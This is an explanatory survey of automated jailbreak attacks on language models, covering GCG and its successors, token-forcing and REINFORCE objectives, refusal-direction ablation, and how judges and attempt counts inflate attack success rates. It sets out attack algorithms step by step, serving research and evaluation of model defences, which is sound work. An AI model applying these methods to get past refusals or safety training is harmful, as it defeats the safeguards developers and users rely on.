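# Automated jailbreak attacks on language models

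## What an automated jailbreak attack is

An automated jailbreak attack is a program that searches for a way to make a language model comply with requests that its developers trained it to refuse. It usually searches for a piece of text, such as a rewording of the request, a story to wrap around it or a string of odd-looking characters to put after it. If the attacker controls the model itself, the program may search over the model's settings instead. People also write jailbreaks by hand, often well, but a program requires less ingenuity for each new request. It also produces a success rate that researchers can compare across models, which is why people who defend models run these attacks too. By August 2026, *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had listed 116 distinct jailbreak attacks.

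### Why a refusal can fail

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one, written $p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n})$. To produce a reply, software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply of $H$ tokens is the product of the steps:

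$$p(x_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}) = \prod_{i=1}^{H} p(x_{n+i} \mid x_{1:n+i-1})$$

A chatbot works the same way. The application joins the developer's standing instructions, the earlier conversation and the user's new message into one long sequence, with special marker tokens between the parts and a final marker that opens the model's turn. This layout is called the chat template. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) point out that it limits attackers, because users can write anything inside their own messages but cannot change the markers, so their words never come directly before the answer.

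A model trained only on internet text will continue a harmful text as readily as a harmless one. Developers therefore train it further, first on tasks phrased as instructions (instruction tuning) and then with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which shifts the model towards answers that human raters prefer. Refusals come from this second round of training. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Anthropic compared models of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters and found that larger RLHF models were harder to provoke into harmful output, while the other types it tested showed no such trend.

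But this training only adjusts the model's weights so that, after most harmful requests, the opening words of a refusal are much more probable than those of an answer. It doesn't add a rule that blocks a topic. The probabilities depend on every token in the sequence, including any that the attacker adds, and no training set covers more than a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. Carlini and colleagues found that a model that begins with harmful output continues producing it without further pressure, so an attacker can influence much of the reply by controlling its first few words.

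Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs*, go further and call jailbreaks inevitable, arguing that training data are always incomplete, language is ambiguous and generation is uncertain. That argument seems to me too broad. It gives reason to expect some errors, but not to conclude that an attacker can, with reasonable effort, find an input that makes a model comply with a chosen request. Only actual attacks can settle that. Testing a model on plain harmful requests is not enough to rule it out, since Mia and colleagues report that modern models resist such requests better than their predecessors did, but that optimised prompts still succeed.

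### The attack loop

Nearly all the programs repeat the same loop. They propose a candidate input, send it to the target model (the model under attack), score the result, and use the score to update the search. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, find this kind of loop in gradient methods, reinforcement learning, genetic search and even human red-teaming, where people look for a model's failures by hand.

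As a toy example, suppose that developers have trained a tiny model never to name a colour, and that its replies open with either "Sorry" or "Sure". The attacker can add two words after the request "Name a colour", chosen from kite, lamp, river and seven. The search starts from "lamp lamp", and one pass generates three variants, each with one word changed. Each variant's score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reply opens with "Sure", so lower is better.

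| Added words | Probability of "Sure" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| lamp lamp (start) | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| kite lamp | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| lamp river | 0.12 | 2.12 |
| seven lamp | 0.01 | 4.61 |

The program keeps "lamp river" and builds the next round of variants from it. It can stop once the probability of "Sure" passes 0.5, because software that always picks the most probable word will then print "Sure". This example has only sixteen possible suffixes, so the program could try them all. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and twenty positions gives about $10^{90}$ suffixes, and the methods differ mainly in how they avoid wasting queries when searching that many.

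### What the attacker can see

In the toy example, the attacker could read the probabilities. Without them, the attacker would learn nothing from the first pass, because all four suffixes produce the same visible reply, "Sorry". The methods an attacker can use therefore depend on how much information each query returns.

| Access | What the attacker gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and gradients (white-box) | All internal values, and how any score would change with a small change in the input | Estimating which token swaps will help before trying them; altering the model itself |
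| Output probabilities | Scores for the possible next tokens | Ranking candidates that all still end in a refusal |
| Text only | The finished reply | Grading the reply, or letting another language model read it and revise the prompt |
| Blocked-or-not signal | A single yes or no | Probing by many queries for the point where the answer flips |

Nasr and colleagues use three levels and group a bare class label with a full text reply. The table separates them because a paragraph of refusal gives an attacker much more information than a one-bit label. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models*, classify attacks that use output probabilities (the second row) as white-box, whereas Nasr and colleagues classify them as black-box. When a paper claims a black-box attack, it is therefore worth checking whether the attacker saw probabilities as well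 as text.

### One request or many, one model or several

The simplest attack optimises an input for a single request, and the next request needs a new search. A universal attack looks for one text that works on many requests. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, wrote the aim as an average over inputs $t$ from a dataset $\mathcal{T}$:

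$$\arg\min_{t_{adv}} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}} \left[ \mathcal{L}(\tilde{y}, f(t_{adv}; t)) \right]$$

Here $t_{adv}$ is the added text, $f$ the model, $\tilde{y}$ the output the attacker wants and $\mathcal{L}$ a loss that falls as that output becomes more likely. The search takes more work, but anyone can then reuse the result without running a search. There is no agreed number of requests an attack must work on to count as universal, so the word means little without the study's threshold.

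In a direct attack, the attacker optimises against the target model itself, while in a transferred attack they optimise against another model, typically one whose weights they hold, and then try the result on the target. Wallace and colleagues optimised single trigger words against two classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested the words on a third. On pairs where the sentence did follow, the third classifier's accuracy fell by an average of 90 percentage points, slightly more than the accuracy of the first two. Transfer is often far weaker. In *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) took 100 prompts that drew toxic text from GPT-2 and gave them to its much larger successor, GPT-3. A fifth of them drew toxic text again.

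### Attack success rate

The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests for which the attack obtains, within a stated number of attempts, a response that a judge counts as harmful. The judge may be a rule written by a person, a classifier or another language model. The number of attempts can matter more than any other part of the definition.

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one language model write half a million questions and put them to a chatbot that ran on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. A classifier marked 3.7% of the replies as offensive, 18,444 in all. A random question from that pool therefore has a 3.7% chance of getting an offensive reply. Sending the same chatbot ten random questions raises the chance of at least one offensive reply to $1 - 0.963^{10}$, or 31%,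 and sending a hundred raises it to 98%.

This arithmetic may not hold for a fixed set of requests, because some requests may be more likely to succeed than others. If half the requests on a test succeed 7.4% of the time and the other half never do, the ASR at one attempt is again 3.7%, but at a hundred attempts it levels off at about 50%. The ASR at one attempt therefore doesn't determine the ASR at a hundred, so a study has to measure both.

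The number of attempts also depends on what is counted as an attempt. According to Nasr and colleagues, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a well-known attack from 2023, optimises a twenty-token suffix over 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total. If researchers then submit only the finished suffix, they may record one attempt in their results table.

### The work before July 2023

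The tools are older than chatbots. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, attacked classifiers that sort news articles by subject, and had to deal with a difficulty that image attacks do not have: one can make a pixel slightly brighter, but there is no slightly different letter. They represented each character as a vector with a one in the place of that character and zeros elsewhere, and took the gradient of the classifier's loss $J$ with respect to it. The estimated effect of replacing character $a$ with character $b$ at position $i$ is then

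$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}$$

One forward and one backward pass through the model give this estimate for every possible swap, while a naive attacker would need a separate forward pass for each. On average, the attack changed about 4% of the characters in an article before the classifier mislabeled it.

Wallace and colleagues applied the same estimate to whole tokens and to many inputs at once. They also moved from classifiers to text generation, with a trigger that made GPT-2 produce racist text whatever the user had written. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) searched for added tokens that would draw out what language models know, rather than for attacks. At each step, the program used the gradient to shortlist the $k$ most promising replacements for one token, then ran the model on each to get the exact score and kept the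 best. With prompts found this way, a model without task-specific training classified film reviews as positive or negative with 91% accuracy. The shortlist followed by an exact check became the core of later jailbreak searches.

Perez and colleagues used a language model to write questions that a real user might ask, because gradient search tends to return gibberish. Their method doesn't need access to the target's weights, only its replies and a classifier to grade them.

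In March 2023, Jones and colleagues introduced ARCA, a gradient-based algorithm that can search for a prompt and its output together. It averages the gradient estimate over several randomly chosen tokens, because an estimate taken at one token is unreliable for tokens far from it. On GPT-2, for three-token toxic outputs that at least one of the tested methods could reach, ARCA found a working prompt 58% of the time. AutoPrompt found one 29% of the time, and GBDA, which replaces the choice of tokens with a smooth probability distribution, 4%. GPT-2 had no refusal training, so these methods did not have to overcome refusals.

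In June 2023, Carlini and colleagues tested ARCA and GBDA on Vicuna, an open chatbot with safety training. They allowed thirty adversarial tokens and counted an attack as successful if a chosen toxic phrase appeared. ARCA succeeded in at most 8% of cases and GBDA in 1%. Their other results make it doubtful that safety training explains these low rates. When the adversarial tokens came before the user's question, ARCA succeeded in 6% of cases on Vicuna and 2% on LLaMA, the underlying model, which had no safety training. The distance between the adversarial tokens and the reply was clearly part of the difficulty.

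"Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?" used tests with known solutions to find out whether the models were robust or the attacks were weak. The researchers searched by brute force for inputs that made GPT-2 produce a very rare token, then checked whether each attack could find any input that did the same. ARCA passed 11.1% of these tests and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens to work with, ARCA still passed only 30.6%. The attacks' failures on Vicuna were therefore weak evidence that Vicuna was robust. Attacks through images, which can be changed in small continuous steps, succeeded every time on the four image-reading models tested. The researchers conjectured that a better text optimiser would succeed as well.

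In July 2023, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang et al.) introduced GCG, which made Vicuna produce 88 of 100 harmful target strings, compared with 25 for AutoPrompt. Other groups that year used an attacker model instead of gradients to revise prompts against the target. In 2024, shared benchmarks such as HarmBench gave researchers a common set of harmful requests for comparing attacks. In 2025, researchers trained attacker models by reinforcement learning, as Nasr and colleagues did against published defences, and also used reasoning models as attackers. In 2026, researchers used agents to write the attack algorithms.

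## What the attacker optimises and how success is judged

In the toy example, the score was the negative logarithm of the probability of one word. Most gradient attacks use the same score for a longer opening. The attacker chooses a target string $x^\star$ of $H$ tokens, and the search looks for a suffix that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^\star_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(x^\star_{n+i} \mid x_{1:n}, x^\star_{n+1:n+i-1})$$

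The token-forcing loss is the negative natural log of the probability that the model assigns to the target string, given the prompt. Suppose the target for a model that must not name colours is "Sure", "it's", "blue". If the first token has probability 0.02, the second 0.5 given the first, and the third 0.8 given the first two, then the whole string has probability 0.008 and the loss is 3.912 + 0.693 + 0.223, or about 4.83. The attacker can compute this without generating a reply, because one forward pass over the prompt followed by the target gives all three probabilities.

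Zou and colleagues use target strings that agree to the request and repeat it. They rejected using a complete harmful answer as the target because many different answers would work and the target would fit only one request. They also found it risky to force only the first token, because a suffix that tells the model to forget the request and tell a joke also makes "Sure" more likely.

The approach depends on a model's tendency to continue a harmful answer once it has begun one, which Carlini and colleagues observed. In ordinary text, instructions usually follow a sentence that promises them. If refusal training mainly taught the model to begin its replies with a refusal, little stops it from continuing a reply that begins differently.

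### When the opening does not bring the answer

In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) ran 800 GCG attacks on Llama-2, Llama-3, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 and labelled the replies by hand. Roughly 90% failed on each model, but in different ways. Llama-2 mostly refused outright, while Gemma-2 rarely did and usually produced the target string followed by an answer that was incomplete, off-topic or sarcastic. Attacks that reached a lower loss met fewer outright refusals, but more than 80% of these attacks still failed.

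Zhu and colleagues also tested prefilling, which writes the target string directly into the model's reply and so produces the same result as a perfect search. The outright refusals disappeared, but most of the other failures remained, so those failures cannot be due to a weak optimiser.

The fixed target wording also makes the search harder. Llama-3 seldom opens a reply with "Sure" but often with "Here", so the search has to force a word that is unnatural for the model. When Zhu and colleagues dropped "Sure" from the targets, the final loss fell and more attacks succeeded.

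The loss also ignores the order of the probabilities. If the three tokens in the toy target had probabilities 0.8, 0.5 and 0.02, the loss would again be 4.83, but the model would open with "Sure" 80% of the time instead of 2%. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Say No*, attribute some of GCG's failures to this. They sampled 50 suffixes at every 25th step of a 500-step search, and the suffix with the lowest loss was not the one with the highest ASR.

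### Penalising refusals and choosing better openings

Zhou and colleagues kept the affirmative target, gave its early tokens more weight, and added a penalty for refusing. (Their printed formula for the weights only adds a constant to the loss, so the code presumably multiplies each token's loss by its weight.) Refusals are easier to describe than harmful answers because they reuse a few stock phrases. If a token in such a phrase has probability $q$, the penalty is $-\log(1-q)$, which is 2.30 at $q = 0.9$ and 0.11 at $q = 0.1$. Reversing the sign of the ordinary loss would also discourage refusals, but that term falls without limit as $q$ approaches zero and would dominate the rest of the objective.

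On Llama-2, this attack had a higher success rate than GCG, whether success was judged by phrase matching or by a trained classifier. On Vicuna and Mistral, both attacks had success rates close to 100%, so those results barely distinguish them. The penalty removes one way of failing, but a reply can still avoid every listed phrase and contain no answer.

Zhu and colleagues instead looked for a better target string for each request and each model. They took candidate openings from models without refusal training and scored them on how often the target model, prefilled with the opening, went on to a complete answer (estimated from 25 sampled continuations), and on how probable the opening was before the attack. Longer openings make a complete answer more likely but are themselves less probable. An attack can also aim at several openings $y_p$ at once by minimising $-\log \sum_p p(y_p \mid x)$,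 which is low if any one of them is likely.

With a 20-token suffix and one chosen opening, GCG's ASR rose from 12.8% to 54.6% on Llama-3 and from 11.2% to 42.0% on Gemma-2. When GCG wrote the entire prompt instead of a suffix, its ASR on Llama-3 rose from 14.1% to 79.5%. The judge that scored the results had also helped choose the openings, which could inflate the gains, but the relative improvements held up under three other judges.

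### Rewarding what the model actually writes

All these objectives still score an opening and hope for the rest. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, score the reply itself. They maximise the expected reward

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\left[R(y)\right]$$

where $R(y)$ is a judge's score between 0 and 1 for reply $y$. If the judge is well calibrated, this expectation is simply the probability of a harmful reply. The difficulty is that replies consist of discrete tokens, so one cannot differentiate through the sampling. REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning, avoids this by sampling $K$ replies, scoring them and estimating the gradient as

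$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[R(y_i) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R(y_j)\right]\nabla \log p(y_i \mid x)$$

The bracket compares each reply with the average of the others. If four replies score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the first gets a weight of 1 and each of the others gets −1/3, so the update makes the first more probable and the others less probable. If all four score 0, every weight is zero and the update has no effect. Geisler and colleagues therefore adjust the baseline slightly so that the update makes all four less probable.

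A safety-trained model rarely produces a harmful reply early in the search, so sampling replies only at random would waste most of the computation. The attack instead uses up to four replies: the usual affirmative opening, a random sample, the greedy reply (produced by always taking the most probable token) and the most probable harmful reply found so far. On Llama 3 8B, the attack success rate was 34% without the last two. Adding the harmful reply raised it to 56%, and adding the greedy reply as well raised it to 73%.

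Ordinary GCG reached 35% on that model with the same 200 requests and 500 steps. On Llama 2 7B, the new objective raised the attack success rate from 32% to 56%. Much of the gain seems to come from how the search picks among candidates, because using the new objective to choose between random token swaps still beat ordinary GCG by a large margin.

Against circuit breakers, a defence that retrains a model to disrupt its own internal processing when it begins harmful output, the attack succeeded on 23% of all requests. The abstract reports a rise from 2% to 50%, but the 50% covers only requests on which the attack had already succeeded against the undefended model, and the attack used those successful replies as starting material.

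### Targeting the refusal direction

An attacker who can read a model's internals need not score its output at all. At each layer, the model represents each token as a long vector of numbers, its activation. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged these vectors over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. They did this at every layer and at each position between the instruction and the reply, then kept the one difference that best switched refusal on and off. This is the refusal direction. Removing it from an activation $x$ means subtracting the part of $x$ that lies along it:

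$$x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}x$$

where $\hat{r}$ is the direction scaled to length one. In 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, this removal sharply reduced refusals of harmful instructions. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless ones, and Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. Arditi and colleagues also report that adversarial suffixes suppress this direction.

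The claim that a single direction controls refusal now looks too strong. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found different directions for 11 categories of refusal, although steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. *Minionese* (2026) reviews work from 2025 that found families of directions able to control refusal, and a separate direction for harmfulness. A jailbroken model may therefore still represent a request as harmful while answering it. Researchers still use the basic method on newer models, and *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applied it to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

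Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, kept GCG's search but replaced the token-forcing loss with the squared component of the activations along the refusal direction. The version that scored best on phrase matching averages this squared component over all layers and token positions, and needs no target string. They trained one suffix per objective for 200 steps on Llama-2-7B and judged the replies in three ways.

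| Attack | Contains no refusal phrase | Unsafe by Llama Guard | Harmful by HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Refusal-direction loss, all layers and positions | 91% | 9% | 1% |
| Direction removed from the activations | 98% | 54% | 62% |

The new loss clearly beats GCG in the first column and nearly matches removing the direction. But HarmBench's classifier found almost no harmful replies from either suffix. The first column also shows a 39% success rate with no attack, so it evidently measures something other than harm. Cakar and colleagues base their claim of improvement on that column, and the other two support it only weakly.

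### Phrase matching and its errors

Phrase matching, the method used for the first column, counts an attack as successful if the reply, or its first few dozen tokens, contains none of a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". It is fast and free, but Zhou and colleagues show that it produces both false positives and false negatives. It accepts replies that repeat the target string without answering, change the subject, or refuse only after the part it checks, and it rejects a harmful answer that ends with a warning about the law.

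Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, measured how much the choice of judge affects the attack success rate (ASR). They ran GCG ten times per request on AdvBench, the set of harmful requests from the original GCG paper. For LLaMA-3.2-1B, the ASR was 68.7% with phrase matching and 39.9% with a GPT-4o judge. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the figures were 93.3% and 62.6%. Phrase matching was useless on GPT-OSS-20B, a larger model that writes out its reasoning, because that reasoning rarely contains the stock refusal phrases. With the GPT-4o judge, the ASR for that model was 4.0%.

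Tan and colleagues compared the two judges with each other, not with human labels, so the gap alone doesn't show which is more accurate. Phrase matching is more likely to be wrong, given the errors that Zhou and colleagues catalogued, but a prompted language model can also overestimate attack success.

### Classifiers and rubrics

Researchers usually check a judge against human labels. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, had five people rate 1,361 replies from "not jailbroken" to "fully jailbroken", rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1, and took the median for each reply. They compared automated judges with these ratings. In the table, a positive bias means the judge overestimates success. The last column is the rank correlation between the judge's ordering of jailbreak methods and the human one, where 1 is perfect agreement.

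| Judge | Bias | Mean absolute error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-phrase matching | +0.484 | 0.580 | −0.394 |
| GPT-4 prompted to rate harm | +0.208 | 0.262 | 0.157 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | −0.161 | 0.197 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.090 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | +0.012 | 0.077 | 0.846 |

Phrase matching did worse than guessing at the ordering: the methods it ranked highest tended to be the ones people ranked low. The HarmBench classifier is a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, trained to answer yes or no to whether a reply shows the harmful behaviour. StrongREJECT asks a language model whether the reply refuses and how specific and convincing it is, each on a scale from 1 to 5 that is then rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

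$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

A reply that doesn't refuse but is rated 4 for being specific and 2 for being convincing scores $(0.75 + 0.25)/2 = 0.5$, whereas phrase matching would count it as a full success.

These accuracy figures depend on which models wrote the replies. Souly and colleagues used replies from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama-2 and a model without safety training. Zhu and colleagues hand-labelled replies from somewhat newer models and found that existing judges overestimated success. On Gemma-2, a true ASR of 10% came out as nearly 40%. StrongREJECT was the most accurate of the three judges they tested. They suggest that the judges were built on replies from older models, which were mostly either plain refusals or plainly harmful. Newer models gave more incomplete or sarcastic answers, which are harder to classify.

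### Jailbreaks that spoil the answer

Souly and colleagues began their work after failing to reproduce a published 43% attack success rate against GPT-4 for requests translated into Scots Gaelic. GPT-4 replied, but its answers were mostly empty or incoherent. To test whether jailbreaks make a model less able to answer, separately from making it more willing, they applied 37 jailbreaks to harmful requests for Dolphin, a model that answers such requests without a jailbreak, and to harmless exam questions for GPT-4o. In both tests, the jailbreaks that most reduced refusals in safety-trained models tended to produce worse answers.

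The size of that trade-off is uncertain because they measured refusals by searching for stock phrases. A jailbreak that turns the output into nonsense also removes those phrases, so it would look as if it had increased compliance. The damage isn't inevitable, since two methods in which an attacker model rewrites the request in ordinary language got useful answers as well as fewer refusals.

### One reply or many

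HarmBench's procedure scores only the greedy reply, which makes results repeatable, but deployed chatbots usually sample their replies. If the greedy reply to a prompt is a refusal but each sampled reply has a 30% chance of being harmful, the greedy test records a failed attack, even though ten independent samples would contain at least one harmful reply 97% of the time. The test can also err in the other direction, because a harmful greedy reply does not imply harmful samples, as Geisler and colleagues acknowledge.

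In one search on Llama 3, a random sample was already harmful at step 7, while the greedy reply became harmful only at step 17. Checking only the greedy reply would have missed the attack's progress for ten steps.

### How a search exploits its judge

A judge that is accurate on average can still make a search look far more successful than it is. Suppose a judge wrongly labels 5% of harmless replies as harmful, independently each time. An attack that never obtains anything harmful then has an ASR of 5% with one attempt per request. If it tries up to 100 candidates per request and stops at the first one the judge accepts, its ASR rises to 99.4%. Optimising for the judge's score can produce even more false positives than independent errors would, because it steers the search towards the kinds of reply the judge misclassifies.

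The same problem affects anyone who picks the best of several attacks. No single jailbreak in the StrongREJECT tests averaged more than 0.74 on any of the three safety-trained models. Choosing the highest-scoring jailbreak for each request raised the average to between 0.95 and 0.99. Some of that rise is real, since different methods work on different requests, but some may come from the judge's errors, because the same scores were used to choose the jailbreaks and to measure their success.

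Geisler and colleagues' GCG results are open to this risk because HarmBench's larger classifier was used both as the reward and as the final judge. They saw no systematic errors in a random selection of replies. They also ran a second search method, projected gradient descent, with a smaller HarmBench classifier as the reward and the larger one as the final judge. ASR on Llama 3 still rose from 57% to 69%, so the gain does not depend on using the same classifier for both. However, both classifiers come from HarmBench and may share mistakes. A stricter test would score new replies to the finished prompts with an unrelated judge and have people label a sample of them.

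## Searching for adversarial suffixes with gradients

Whatever objective an attacker chooses, the search has to find tokens that improve it. Gradient descent, the method developers use to train neural networks, changes numbers a little at a time in the direction that lowers the loss, but tokens can't be changed in small steps. The model uses a table to convert each token into a vector, called its embedding, and the points between the embeddings of "lamp" and "river" don't correspond to anything a user could type.

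An attacker can still take the gradient of the loss with respect to a token's one-hot vector, the encoding in ones and zeros that HotFlip used for characters. But a small step away from "lamp" gives a blend such as 0.97 lamp, 0.02 river and 0.01 kite. Rounding the blend to the nearest token gives "lamp" again, so the token never changes. The gradient is more useful for guessing which whole-token swaps are worth testing, which is how HotFlip and AutoPrompt used it.

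### How GCG works

Zou and colleagues built greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) on that guess. The attack starts from a placeholder suffix, usually a row of exclamation marks, and repeats five steps. With the settings from 2023, they are:

1. Run the model once forwards and once backwards to get the gradient of the loss with respect to the one-hot vector at each of 20 suffix positions.
2. At each position, shortlist the k = 256 tokens with the most negative gradient entries.
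3. Build 512 candidate suffixes. For each one, pick a position at random, pick a token at random from that position's shortlist, and change only that token.
4. Run the model on every candidate to get its exact loss.
5. Replace the current suffix with the candidate that has the lowest loss.

As in HotFlip, the estimated effect of a swap is the gradient entry for the new token minus the entry for the old one. The old token's entry is the same for every replacement at a given position, so GCG can build each shortlist from the new tokens' entries alone.

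In the toy example, the suffix "lamp lamp" has a loss of 3.91. Suppose the gradient gives these values for three of the possible swaps:

| Swap | Entry for new word | Entry for "lamp" | Estimated change in loss | Exact change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First word to "kite" | −0.6 | 0.5 | −1.1 | −0.91 |
| First word to "seven" | −0.9 | 0.5 | −1.4 | +0.70 |
| Second word to "river" | −0.7 | 0.4 | −1.1 | −1.79 |

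The gradient ranks "seven" first, but that swap raises the loss. The gradient gives a linear estimate, which can be wrong for a change as large as replacing a whole token. The exact check in step 4 catches the error, and the search continues from "lamp river". In the published algorithm, step 5 takes the best candidate even if its loss is higher than the current suffix's, so the loss can rise from one iteration to the next.

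With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 20-token suffix has 640,000 possible single swaps. Testing all of them for one step would take two and a half times as many forward passes as the 256,000 in a full GCG run. The shortlists reduce the 640,000 swaps to 5,120, and each step tests about a tenth of those. Computing the gradient adds little work, since a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes.

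Many runs succeed well before step 500. Wang and Qi (2025), in *Augmented Adversarial Trigger Learning*, reran GCG with 256 candidates per step. It needed an average of 19 steps on Vicuna, 81 on Mistral and 534 on Llama-2, where the limit was 1,000. They cut the Llama-2 average to 41 by changing only the loss.

### Why searching every position helped

To compare optimisers, Zou and colleagues tried to make two models print 100 harmful strings exactly, using a prompt made up only of 20 tokens that the optimiser could change. This test needs no judge because only an exact match counts. They also tested adversarial suffixes on 100 harmful requests, and counted any reasonable attempt to comply as a success.

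| Method | Exact strings, Vicuna-7B | Exact strings, Llama-2-7B | Requests, Vicuna-7B | Requests, Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88% | 57% | 99% | 56% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 3% | 95% | 45% |
| PEZ | 0% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| GBDA | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |

PEZ and GBDA optimise continuous stand-ins for the tokens. Each ran 16 parallel searches of 500 steps, or 8,000 forward and backward passes, which is about a tenth of GCG's computation. Their scores of zero therefore exaggerate the difference between the methods.

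AutoPrompt had the same number of candidate evaluations as GCG, so that comparison is fairer. The only difference is that AutoPrompt chooses one position before testing any swaps, while GCG tests swaps at all positions and keeps the best. Zou and colleagues call the effect of this difference surprisingly large and do not isolate its cause, but the toy example suggests one. If the search had chosen the first word in advance, the best result it could have found was "kite lamp", with a loss of 3.00, although changing the second word would have lowered the loss to 2.12. AutoPrompt also wastes evaluations at these settings, because a shortlist of 256 tokens at one position allows at most 256 different swaps.

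On Vicuna, AutoPrompt almost matched GCG when any compliant answer counted. The better search mattered mainly on harder tasks, such as exact strings.

### What later methods change

Dozens of papers have since modified GCG, usually with their own models, budgets and measures of success. *Claudini* (2026), a paper about agents that write attack algorithms, compares 33 methods on the same task. Each method had to find a 15-token suffix that makes a model print ten random tokens. The budget was $10^{17}$ floating-point operations (FLOPs), enough for roughly 500 GCG steps on a model with 7 billion parameters. The table gives the average loss per target token over five models. The last column gives the loss after Optuna, a program that searches for good settings, tried 100 configurations of the method on one of the models.

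| Method | Main idea | Loss | Loss after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-GCG-LSGM | Rescale gradients inside the model | 3.23 | 2.97 |
| TAO | Choose swaps by direction, then by size | 3.26 | 3.46 |
| MAC | Average gradients over steps | 3.85 | 2.74 |
| MC-GCG | Merge several swaps | 3.88 | 3.20 |
| Probe sampling | Screen candidates with a small model | 4.10 | – |
| GCG | – | 4.43 | 3.26 |
| PGD | Continuous blends of tokens | 4.44 | – |
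| ADC | Continuous blends that narrow over time | 4.47 | 6.03 |
| AutoPrompt | One position per step | 9.24 | – |
| GBDA | Continuous blends of tokens | 11.01 | – |
| PEZ | Continuous stand-ins | 11.21 | – |

**Momentum.** Every swap changes the context of the other tokens, so a gradient from a single step is noisy. MAC replaces the current gradient $g_t$ with a running average:

$$m_t = \mu m_{t-1} + (1-\mu) g_t$$

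If a token's average is −3 and its new gradient entry is +1, then with $\mu = 0.4$ the new average is −0.6, so the token can stay on the shortlist despite one unfavorable entry.

**Several swaps and better starts.** GCG tests 512 swaps and keeps only one, even though many of the others may also have lowered the loss. Jia and colleagues proposed combining the best few in a single update. The combination must be tested too, because two swaps, such as "kite" and "river", may each help alone but do badly together. For a hard request, their method also starts the search from a suffix that worked on an easier one. They named the method I-GCG, but *Claudini* lists it as MC-GCG and uses the name I-GCG for a different method by Li and colleagues. That method reduces the gradients that pass through each layer's own computation, so that the gradients through the skip connections around the layers count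 for more.

Exact evaluation of candidate suffixes takes up nearly all of GCG's computation. Probe sampling first scores the candidates with a small draft model, then runs the target model only on the promising ones. Screening 512 candidates with a model of half a billion parameters takes about as much computation as 37 passes through a model of 7 billion. The saving depends on how closely the draft model's ranking of candidates matches the target model's, and a suitable small model does not always exist.

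**Continuous relaxation.** The other way to handle discrete tokens is to let each position hold a blend of tokens during the search and feed the model the weighted average of their embeddings. Gradient descent then works as usual. After each step, PGD (projected gradient descent) moves the weights back to values that are non-negative and sum to one. At the end, the attacker has to pick real tokens, and a blend with a low loss can turn into a token string with a high loss. ADC reduces this problem by narrowing the blends as the search progresses. If on average $w$ of the target tokens are still wrong, each position may blend at most $2^w$ tokens. With ten target tokens, this limit falls from 1,024 when all are wrong to one when none are. ADC's results vary widely between models. Its loss of 0.27 on Gemma-2-2B was the lowest of any method on that model, but its loss of 8.62 on Qwen-2.5-7B was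 worse than GCG's 7.62.

The last column of the table casts doubt on much of this progress. Tuning brought plain GCG to 3.26, level with the best untuned methods and ahead of MAC, MC-GCG and probe sampling at their default settings. Some successors keep an advantage when they are tuned too, and I-GCG without the LSGM restriction reached 2.51. But a new method that beats GCG at its 2023 settings may not beat a tuned GCG.

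The random targets measure only how well a method optimises, not what it gains from knowledge of refusals. The researchers removed refusal penalties, judges and similar components before the test. The REINFORCE attack had raised success rates on Llama 3 with a judge's score as its reward, but it finished near the bottom without that judge.

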